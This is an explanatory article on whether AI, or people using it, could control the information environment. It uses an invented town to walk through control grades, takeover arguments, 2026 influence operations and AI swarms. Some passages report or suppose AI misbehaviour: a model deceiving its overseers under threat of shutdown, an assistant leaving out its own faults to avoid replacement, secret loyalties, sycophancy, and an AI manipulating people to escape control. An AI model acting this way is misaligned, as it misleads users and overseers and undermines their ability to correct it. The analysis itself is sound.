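# Could an AI control the news and the internet, and how could anyone tell?

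## What it would mean to control the information environment

The information environment is the set of channels through which people learn about events they did not witness, including eyewitnesses, newsrooms, social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants. Some researchers in AI safety and media studies worry that a capable AI, or people using one, could come to control what the public learns about the world, and that the public might have no way to tell.

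The terms used to discuss this worry are loosely defined. *What is an information ecosystem* (Information Matters, 2023) notes that writers usually treat "information ecosystem", a near-synonym for "information environment", as intuitive and leave it undefined. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic risks" for anything in AI that threatens people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well, including both deliberate misuse and unintended harm. Control is a narrower idea because it implies that someone or something is steering the information environment.

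Most of the AI discussed here runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce and rework text. A chatbot, or AI assistant, uses such a model to write answers to the questions people type. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight, for instance by taking actions on the web or handing tasks to other agents.

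### From event to belief

Nobody has the time or means to check everything in person. People therefore depend on the testimony of others, from scientists to journalists, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. That testimony passes through several intermediaries.

Weirbridge is an invented town with one newspaper, one social feed and one AI assistant. The event happens on a Tuesday night, when a pump fails at the waterworks and untreated river water enters the mains. A chlorine sensor (the instrument) registers the change, and a night operator (the witness) notices the reading. The sensor's log and the operator's note form the record. At the newsroom stage, on Wednesday, a reporter reads the log, phones the operator and writes a story. The publisher, who owns the paper and is legally responsible for it, decides whether to print the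 story. Then the feed's ranking system sets how high it appears on each resident's screen, or the assistant includes it in an answer about whether the water is safe. Finally, the reader either believes it and boils the water, or doesn't.

The damage depends on where someone interferes. Tampering with the sensor makes every later stage wrong, even if every journalist is honest, but after tampering with the feed, anyone who asks can still see the log.

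Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, counted some seven or eight steps between a foreign event and the page of a Norwegian newspaper. They hypothesized that people at every step select what seems newsworthy and then accentuate whatever made it seem so. They had no independent account of the events, so they could not test for distortion directly, but they could count sources. In 1,262 cuttings about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, foreign press agencies supplied about 95% of the news items. A Norwegian who read all four papers in the sample, two radical and two conservative, was mostly reading the same few agencies. The papers would count as four independent sources only if an error in one did not make the same error in another more likely.

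At the reader's end, the ranking stage has become more important. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) summarises a survey of 48 markets by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In that survey, 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. AI assistants are still a small source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of people call AI their main source.

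An assistant does more than rank stories. Among people who use chatbots for news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, so a single piece of software takes over the ranking system's job and some of the work of the newsroom and the reader. Across 27 markets, 9% of all respondents use chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is a little under half of the users. Marchal and colleagues think AI could also move into reporting and into archives, where software that reorganises records would affect which of them people can still find.

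### Four grades of control

"Control" can mean anything from a nuisance to a prison, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

Pollution is adding false or worthless material to a channel without controlling what else it carries. Suppose a prankster uses a language model to write two thousand posts about poisoned wells and puts them on the Weirbridge feed, and residents scroll past them. The feed is now a worse source of news, but residents' opinions haven't changed.

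Influence is a measurable change in what an audience believes or does. Suppose the next batch of posts comes from accounts that have names and histories and argue back when residents challenge them. The share of residents who think the mayor hid the leak rises from 20% before the campaign to 35% after it. In a similar town without the campaign, the share stays at 20%, which suggests that opinion would not have shifted anyway. Whoever ran the accounts has influenced Weirbridge but still doesn't control the rest of the feed, where the newspaper's rebuttal appears directly below the posts. Bengio and colleagues found that influence by AI outside the laboratory has been documented but is not yet widespread.

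Capture means deciding what a given channel carries, ranks or leaves out. The feed's owner captures it by changing a setting so that no post about water appears. But residents who read the newspaper go on boiling their water, so this capture has hardly any influence. The grades rank how much of the supply a controller holds, which makes them a poor guide to harm. A successful campaign of fake accounts can do more damage than a captured feed that everyone ignores.

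Total control means deciding what arrives through every channel an observer can reach. In Weirbridge, that would mean controlling the newspaper, the feed and the assistant, as well as the telephone, the neighbours, the visitor from the next town and the smell of the water. Whether control is total depends on the observer. A housebound resident whose only channel is the assistant is under total control as soon as someone takes control of the assistant, while the family next door, who can reach other channels, is not. A resident who could open the newspaper but never does is not under total control either, although she may end up believing the same things as the housebound resident.

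*Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, describes a real case that comes close. An island had no telegraph cable, and a British mail steamer called there once every sixty days. In mid-September 1914 the English, French and German residents went to the quay to hear the verdict in a Paris murder trial, and learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. Nobody had deceived them, but a dishonest captain could have told them whatever he liked about Europe, and they would have had to wait for another ship to learn the truth.

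Lippmann's account also suggests where such control would break down. People respond to a picture of the world, which he calls a pseudo-environment, but their actions take effect in the world itself. A false picture can last a long time if it leads only to thoughts and feelings, but if it leads people to act on things or on other people, the results soon contradict it. For example, people in Weirbridge who drank contaminated tap water because they were told it was safe would have stomach cramps within days, but they might never discover a lie about a distant war.

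### Falsehood, persuasion and manipulation

None of the four grades requires a lie. The newspaper's accurate front page was also influence, because it changed what people believed and drank.

False or misleading material is usually called disinformation if people spread it in order to deceive, and misinformation if they pass it on without meaning to deceive. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK Government Office for Science, uses this distinction in its introduction, but its table of definitions refers to intent to harm. A website that invents stories for advertising money intends to deceive its readers but not to harm them. Intent to deceive is the more useful test, though Baird and colleagues warn that intent is often hard to establish and changes as material spreads. For example, a deliberate lie becomes misinformation when someone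 who believes it forwards it.

Manipulation is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to honest and rational argument that leads them to endorse the new belief as their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the manipulator deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the other person's autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that manipulation overlaps with persuasion and "often" works covertly.

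Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation because each simple test misclassifies familiar cases. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, starts with the idea that manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. But dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, and it hardly seems manipulative. Another test defines manipulation as hidden influence, and Klenk asks what has to be hidden. If it is how the message was produced, then every unlabelled AI text is manipulative, even a correct bus timetable. Some manipulation is also visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists emotional blackmail, where a man makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way, though it acknowledges that not everyone will call every tactic on its list manipulation.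 Nor does manipulation have to bypass reasoning. A candidate who fakes piety gives devout voters an apparent reason to support him and relies on them to reason from it.

A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses people's awareness or understanding. This covers the fake accounts in Weirbridge, whose readers do not know they are arguing with software, but it is unclear whether it covers emotional blackmail. An experiment that shows changed opinions has therefore measured influence. Deciding whether that influence was manipulation requires a further judgement, and careful people can disagree about it.

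### Who would be doing the controlling

The most familiar controller is a government or company that uses AI as a tool. For example, the water company in Weirbridge hires an agency, which has AI agents run the accounts for the company's purposes.

A small group holding the strongest AI would be in a different position. A dozen people at the firm behind the assistant, for example, might have a private system well ahead of anything the newspaper, the regulator or a rival firm can run. Their purposes would still be human, but nobody else would have comparable means to answer them or check what they do.

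The remaining possibility is an AI pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Loss of control is the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In Weirbridge, an assistant might leave reports of its own faults out of its answers because those reports could lead to its replacement, although no one at the firm asked it to. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2024 experiment that partly illustrates this. Researchers told Claude 3 Opus, a language model, to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down. In its written reasoning, the model favoured being vague and redirecting attention, and its answers were misleading. Because the researchers had supplied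 the goal, the experiment shows that a model can deceive in the service of a goal, but not how it would acquire one by itself.

All of these cases look the same to a resident, because in each one a story is missing. They differ in the evidence they leave. A company that orders a campaign leaves contracts, invoices and employees who may talk. A dozen insiders leave less evidence, and an AI acting on its own aims might leave only its logs, with no human accomplice.

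### Hard cases

Suppose a resident asks the assistant about the water and it replies with a reassuring test result that does not exist. Such errors, which engineers call hallucinations, have been common. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites a 2025 audit, linked to the BBC, that found significant issues in 51% of AI answers about BBC content. The false answer is misinformation and pollutes the channel, but that alone does not make it control, which also requires a controller whose ends the result serves. A single answer will rarely show whether there is a controller. A long run of answers might, if the errors keep favouring the water company, though unbalanced training texts could produce the same bias by accident.

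The newspaper's editor prints only true stories but leaves out the leak. This is capture by the definition above, but so is ordinary editing, since a page has room for only some stories. Capture is therefore not wrong in itself, but it becomes deceptive when the editor selects stories to leave readers with a picture the editor knows is false. Baird and colleagues' example of propaganda is wartime messaging that omits unfavourable facts, which need not contain any false statements. A fact-checker could find nothing to correct in the newspaper, so it would take another channel, such as a post from the night operator, to expose the omission.

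The feed that maximises clicks is the hardest of the three to classify. Experts consulted by Baird and colleagues say that outrage produces engagement, which produces advertising revenue, so a system that ranks by engagement keeps promoting material that enrages people. In Weirbridge, the post accusing the mayor climbs above the notice explaining how long to boil the water, though nobody at the company has any view about water. This is capture, because the company's rule decides what ranks, and probably influence as well, even though nobody set out to have a political effect. It is not quite an AI with aims of its own, because the company chose the aim, and the tilt towards outrage is a side effect of using clicks as a stand-in for what readers value. But the company already controls the order of posts on every resident's screen, and a new owner could use that control for politics by changing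 the ranking rule, which residents cannot see.

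## The argument that a capable AI could take control, premise by premise

Changing the ranking rule on one town's feed is a long way from controlling what a whole country learns about the world. The people who worry most about AI and the information environment think that a capable system, or whoever runs one, could cover much of that distance. Their argument has six premises, though few of them write out all six:

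1. AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply.
2. AI can change people's minds.
3. AI, or whoever runs it, can reach large audiences or hold the channels that reach them.
4. Corrections will not catch up.
5. The manipulation will go unnoticed, or people will notice it and fail to repair the damage.
6. Some person or some AI would want to do it.

### What each premise would establish

An AI that can make falsehoods cheaply can fill the news and the internet with them, but people may ignore them. The two thousand posts about poisoned wells cost almost nothing to make, and people in Weirbridge scrolled past them. The argument that an AI could influence people needs the further premise that AI can change minds. If that premise is true, the AI doesn't have to use falsehoods.

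The premise about reach joins two different claims with an "or". One is about reaching more people, which increases influence. The other is about controlling a channel, which is capture even if nobody believes what the channel carries. The two are easy to confuse, but fake accounts can reach every phone in Weirbridge without controlling the feed.

If corrections come late or nobody notices the manipulation, influence and capture last longer, but they don't spread to new channels. Motive affects only whether somebody will use the abilities described in the other premises, and doesn't add control of any grade.

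All six premises could be true even if nobody has total control. Total control requires controlling every channel an observer can reach, which is much harder to establish than control of some channels, and most versions of the argument include no support for it.

The argument also needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, the probability of all six would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that is good at changing minds is likely to be good at avoiding suspicion too, which would raise the figure. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Deliberate pollution needs only two, that falsehoods are cheap to produce and that there is a motive, so the same made-up numbers give it a probability of 64%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence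 for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. For example, hardly anyone now disputes that AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce, but that is little evidence for the premises about correction or motive.

### Versions in which the AI has its own aims

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included manipulation in his account of how an AI could take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists "social manipulation" as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to such an AI. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI would use manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it favours. It need not start with this skill, because a system that was strong at AI research might be able to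 develop it.

Bostrom's version requires less control of the news than one might expect, because an AI that wants to get out of a laboratory only has to influence the few people who can let it out. The public may never hear of it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also treats persuasion as one source of power among several, alongside science, engineering and strategy. Carlsmith adds the condition that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, which he calls agentic planning. Without it, even a very persuasive system would be a tool for somebody else.

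Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, and only the second involves an AI with its own aims. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and whatever they can't measure suffers. For example, a developer can ask users whether an answer convinced them, but may need an expert to check whether it was correct. Training on what users say produces systems that convince people, even though no one set out to mislead them.

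In the second part, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and these come to dominate what a system does until something suddenly breaks. Christiano uses "influence" to include money, computing power and responsibility for decisions, as well as the ability to shift opinion, so a system could gain a lot of it without affecting the news.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, turns the idea into a story. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of executives and officials largely by being useful to them, and they let it make more and more of the decisions.

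### Trust without persuasion

A more recent version of the argument starts from that kind of trust. It holds that people will defer to AI because its advice is usually good, so the AI would need hardly any skill at persuasion.

Suppose the mayor of Weirbridge has relied on the assistant for two years. It once told her to repair a bridge, she ignored it, and the town suffered heavy losses. Now it tells her, falsely, that the engineer at the waterworks exaggerates every problem, and this advice looks no different from the good advice that came before. She reads the same claim in a consultant's report and a memo from her own staff. The consultant and the staff both used the same assistant to write them, so she thinks she has three sources when she has one. If she asks for the case against the claim, the assistant chooses which counterarguments to give her.

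One reply is that governments already have advisers who overstate the threats in their own field or favor one party, and democracies have survived them. That comparison seems about right for AI that is roughly as good as a human expert, but it gets weaker as the AI improves. A mayor can compare what different human advisers tell her and make the final judgment herself. Both checks weaken if every adviser uses the same system and the questions come too fast or get too complicated for her to follow. A competing AI might expose misleading advice, if someone has arranged for it to check and the two systems have no reason to collude. Much depends on whether decision-makers keep a second, independent source.

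### Versions that need only people

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a route to disaster without any scheming machine in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020). The Center is a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI. Kokotajlo listed six kinds of tool:

- analysers, which test what message works on whom
- feeders, which choose people's daily information
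- chatbots
- coaches, which advise a human persuader on what to say next
- drugs that make people more suggestible
- inputs that hijack other AIs

Most of these tools existed in weak form at the time, and none needs goals of its own. Political movements, firms and governments would supply the goals and use the tools to win converts and keep existing followers. Kokotajlo expected fewer and stronger ideologies, because the largest groups have the most money and data. He also thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, which would make control of news channels more important than the ability to fabricate stories.

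Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that truth would win if every side had equally good software for making arguments, because the previous two decades of internet use did not seem to have had that effect. That is thin evidence, because much else changed in those decades. Despite the six tools, his overall forecast was mild, with slow progress, improving defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason together. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than aligning AI with human intentions. He thought even a modest decline would matter, because a society that reasons less well is worse at noticing and fixing its problems. Those problems include the decline itself, so this is an argument for the premise that damage will go unrepaired.

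*Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI even if no one seizes it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. Economies, states and cultures currently need human labour, thought and consent to function, so ordinary people have some influence over the powerful because they can strike, shop elsewhere or vote. As AI replaces people in each role, that influence may weaken. Publishers and governments would then have less and less reason to care whether the public was well informed.

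Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the risk of a small group of people taking control. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described three processes that reinforce one another: deliberate power grabs, the loss of most people's economic leverage, and damage to society's ability to make sense of events. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a giant company today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse, but a large AI workforce would remove that need.

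In Hadshar's scenario for the United States, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape the information environment. Qureshi asked why people would believe what an AI told them about its own powerful backers. Hadshar answered that people have learned to trust parts of the internet, and that news will come too fast for anyone to follow without an AI to filter it. She conceded that if AI information became bad enough, people might stop using it. A filter that is somewhat biased but too useful to give up would therefore be more dangerous than a very bad one. She also thought the habits of journalists and judges might matter more than those of the general public.

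All of this depends on a forecast that AI will become more capable. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level. Her concern is that AI will eventually do most or all human work.

### Who would want to do it

The evidence of motive is strongest for states. According to a US indictment, the Russian operation that interfered in the 2016 election had a budget of over $1.25 million a month. Estimates from the same period suggest that people working for the Chinese government wrote roughly half a billion social media posts a year to steer discussion. Both efforts predate capable language models and relied on paid staff. AI lets such governments do the same work for less money.

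Firms mostly want revenue, and pursuing it can be enough to distort what people hear, even if nobody at the firm has a view about what users should believe. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update that flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term user feedback. Hadshar told Qureshi that she expects more deliberate manipulation later, with AI-powered companies and states competing by poisoning public opinion against their rivals.

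The argument that a misaligned AI could take control is mainly theoretical. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, more resources, continued operation and freedom to act will often help, so it might try to influence what its overseers learn. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning but say it depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power. They also point out that an AI can behave dangerously without being hostile. The experiment with Claude 3 Opus is only partial evidence, since the researchers supplied the goal. Even an AI that deceived its overseers might not try to control the news, because misleading a few engineers could be a better way to avoid shutdown than misleading the public.

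These motives can also mix. Hadshar discusses "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve them covertly while it appears to serve its users. To anyone outside the plot, the model would seem to have its own aims, though it would be pursuing that person's. She notes that audits to remove secret loyalties could also remove a safeguard, because a well-meaning company might build in such a loyalty so that it could disable its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power.

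The premise about motive is close to certain for pollution and influence, but much less certain for total control. A handful of governments have tried to gain something like it within their own borders, but most propagandists and advertisers have no use for it.

### How experts rank the risk

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to find out which AI risks experts consider most serious. In this method, a panel answers the same questions anonymously in several rounds, and members can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163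 people judged each one. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global breakdown of truth and trust in which people can no longer discern facts.

"False or misleading information" ranked fifth for severity, at 3.44 out of 5. The top three risks scored 3.49, so the order among the highest-ranked risks means little. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, it was no longer among the risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

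That ranking is weaker evidence about control than it might seem, because the definition covers AI systems that spread errors inadvertently. Two other categories are closer to control. One is deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The other, "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", refers to personalised falsehoods that leave people with no shared facts, so it is closer to influence than to clutter. When the whole panel picked up to three risks that worried them most, 22.1% chose disinformation and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality. Disinformation ranked third, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%), and loss of consensus reality tied for fourth.

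These numbers are best read as a measure of concern among people who work on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The panel members also disagreed with each other. One argued that the extra harm from AI misinformation is limited, because most people already know little about public affairs and pick up false beliefs from television.

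Several researchers outside the panel reject particular premises. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people's minds are not easy to change because they check new claims against what they already believe and against the source's record. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, reject the premise that making falsehoods easier to produce leads to influence, because falsehood was never in short supply and most people pay it little attention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of superhuman persuasion. They predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

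All three objections are about influence. They hardly weaken the argument about capture, because the owner of a feed decides what it carries, however hard its readers are to persuade. Mercier's account also gives little reason to worry less about deference. He says people check a source's record, and the mayor does this when she trusts her assistant because it has been right for two years.

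## Fabricated news, people and agreement

The first premise, that AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply, makes claims about both cost and realism. Both claims hold up well for a single fake article or recording, less well for a fake newspaper with a staff and a history, and least well for a fake majority of townspeople.

### What has become cheap

*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses the researcher Emilio Ferrara's four layers of fabrication. Synthetic content is a single piece of text, image, audio or video. A synthetic identity is an invented person who stays consistent over time. In synthetic interaction, that person replies to, befriends and argues with real people. Synthetic institutions are fake outlets and organisations that make a claim look widely supported. In Weirbridge, the four layers might be a cloned recording of the mayor admitting to the leak,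 a "retired water engineer" who has posted about fishing for a year, his chats with worried parents, and a Weirbridge Water Safety Institute that quotes him.

Fabricated news articles now cost almost nothing to write. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to price text), and a token is about three-quarters of a word, a 600-word article costs 0.8 cents and 10,000 articles cost $80. By comparison, the Russian operation's monthly budget in 2016 was over $1.25 million. Loth and colleagues write that computing power has replaced human labour as the limit on disinformation campaigns. That seems right for writing text but too strong for a whole campaign, since operators still need accounts that platforms don't ban and people who read what they post.

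People are poor at spotting fabricated media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found average accuracy of 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. Guessing would score 50%. Generators have improved since those experiments, so people would probably score lower now. But the participants usually had only the item itself to judge by, whereas a resident who hears a strange recording of the mayor can phone the town hall to check.

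AI-run accounts can also pass for human in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when it wasn't. Fooling a judge for five minutes is very different from fooling readers over a year of posts, but models have also improved a great deal since the study.

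### News sites without a newsroom

*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 one investigator had identified more than 15,000 French AI-generated news sites, and that there were thousands more elsewhere. The count is evidence that such sites are cheap to set up, but it doesn't measure how many people read them.

Buying a real newspaper is one way to get readers. In autumn 2026 the news site Futurism investigated three Australian brothers whose company, Brown Brothers Media, had bought dozens of genuine news outlets. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, from a global network of investigative reporters, summarises the findings. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with invented credentials. After Futurism contacted it, the company deleted dozens of the profiles and later admitted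 that the bylines "did not identify real people", but it kept publishing AI-generated stories under "editorial team" bylines or the names of real people. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company had halted publication, at least for now.

An owner who buys the Weirbridge newspaper and replaces its staff with software decides everything the paper carries. This goes beyond pollution to the capture of one small channel. The owner also gains the readers' existing trust, which the paper earned without AI.

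*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) is a rare before-and-after study of a propaganda site with links to Russia that began using AI tools partway through its life. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good support for the premise that AI makes falsehoods easy to produce. But the site's owners may have changed other things at the same time, and the study didn't measure whether the extra articles changed the opinions of the site's actual readers.

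### Operations exposed in 2026

Most of what the public knows about covert campaigns that use AI comes from the companies whose tools the operators used. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the best documented case of the year. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia and that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars and published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably and marked down Western countries.

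Very little of this came from ChatGPT. The operators used it to write social media posts and replies and to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. None of the articles on the website came from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong name. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Slavic word for traffic light, which suggests machine translation.

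The institute also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that it "strongly rejects" being described as a fake think tank. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

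OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers two more campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators set up a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, supposedly to study the Indian diaspora there. They hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did honest research without knowing who they worked for. Meanwhile, the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of these fakes spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

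The Iranian campaign had much more success with articles by fake journalists than with comments on social media. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles, and one of those outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The same people also posted batches of comments on social media, which almost nobody noticed. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that many of the comments' few likes came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI grades campaigns on a six-step scale of how far they spread beyond their own accounts. It gave the articles a 4 and the comments a 2. The Burke Institute campaign was at the lower end of 3.

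The fake reporters did better because editors let them into channels that already had readers. Editors might have stopped them by asking for a video call. OpenAI had banned all of the accounts by August 2026, but the most recent article it found dates from October, so the bans weren't enough to stop them.

The Iranian operators also exaggerated their success. Iran Journal reports that their internal figures counted views of the posts they commented under, rather than views of the comments. OpenAI called this misleading. Anyone who later takes these figures at face value will overestimate the campaign's reach.

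A Chinese campaign from earlier in the year achieved less. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that generated posts against building data centres in the United States. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* called the effect "basically nothing".

OpenAI can only report operations that used its services and that it caught. A careful operator could download an open-weight model, whose files are available to anyone, and run it on private machines where OpenAI couldn't see it. The company also has an interest in showing that its product did little harm. These cases are therefore decent evidence of how operators work but weak evidence of how many there are. In the October cases, OpenAI was struck by how closely the operations resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

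### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

Twenty-two researchers, including Nick Bostrom and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, think the next step will look different. In January 2026 the journal *Science* published their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

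1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform.
4. They need little human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts, or botnets, mostly repeat the same message on a schedule. Platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Agents in a swarm could post at irregular hours, use local slang and disagree about details, which would remove that similarity. They could also try thousands of versions of a message and spread whichever worked.

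Schroeder and colleagues most fear synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. People partly judge what is true and what is acceptable to say by what others seem to think. This is often sensible, because independent opinions are evidence. Suppose a resident of Weirbridge thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the mayor hid the leak. Five neighbours tell her he did, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If they reached their views separately, each one doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 4, or about 89%. If all five are repeating one honest neighbour, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, or about 33%. If one operator runs all five accounts and would make the accusation whether or not it was true, her estimate should stay at 20%.

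The resident sees the same five messages in each case, and her mistake is treating them as independent. A swarm can exploit this mistake without any convincing forgery. It can also make a view look popular with both sides by placing agents in communities that rarely talk to each other.

A swarm could also do harm in two ways that don't depend on anyone believing it. It could harass a journalist or a whistleblower with thousands of tailored messages until the target stops posting, which would give someone who doesn't own the platform crude control over what appears there. An operator might also welcome the swarm's exposure, since people who learn that much of the conversation is fake may stop trusting the rest and accuse real users of being bots.

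Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They treat it as documented that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, that fabricated news outlets now influence debates, and that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. They call the ways AI swarms could harm democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated messages and don't check where they come from. Their projections include one operator running thousands of personas, millions of small experiments on audiences, and a slow erosion of trust in courts and election authorities. They also list trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified outlets. Platforms would have a reason to step in if users began to leave, though they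 might do only enough to keep them.

Based on public evidence, none of the 2026 operations described above was a swarm. The Iranian operators had lasting identities and worked on several platforms, but people typed the requests in Persian, and the comments often appeared only minutes apart. The technical components of a swarm do exist, since AI agents already work in large teams on other tasks. The lack of a well-documented case is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially because a good swarm would be hard to document.

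### Elections in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported that the campaigns the company had stopped had gained no significant audience by using its services. Many people had expected AI fakes to matter a great deal that year, when a large part of the world voted. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) described an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to write about the US and British elections. The group posted long articles on five websites and short comments on X under more than a dozen fake personas.

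Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

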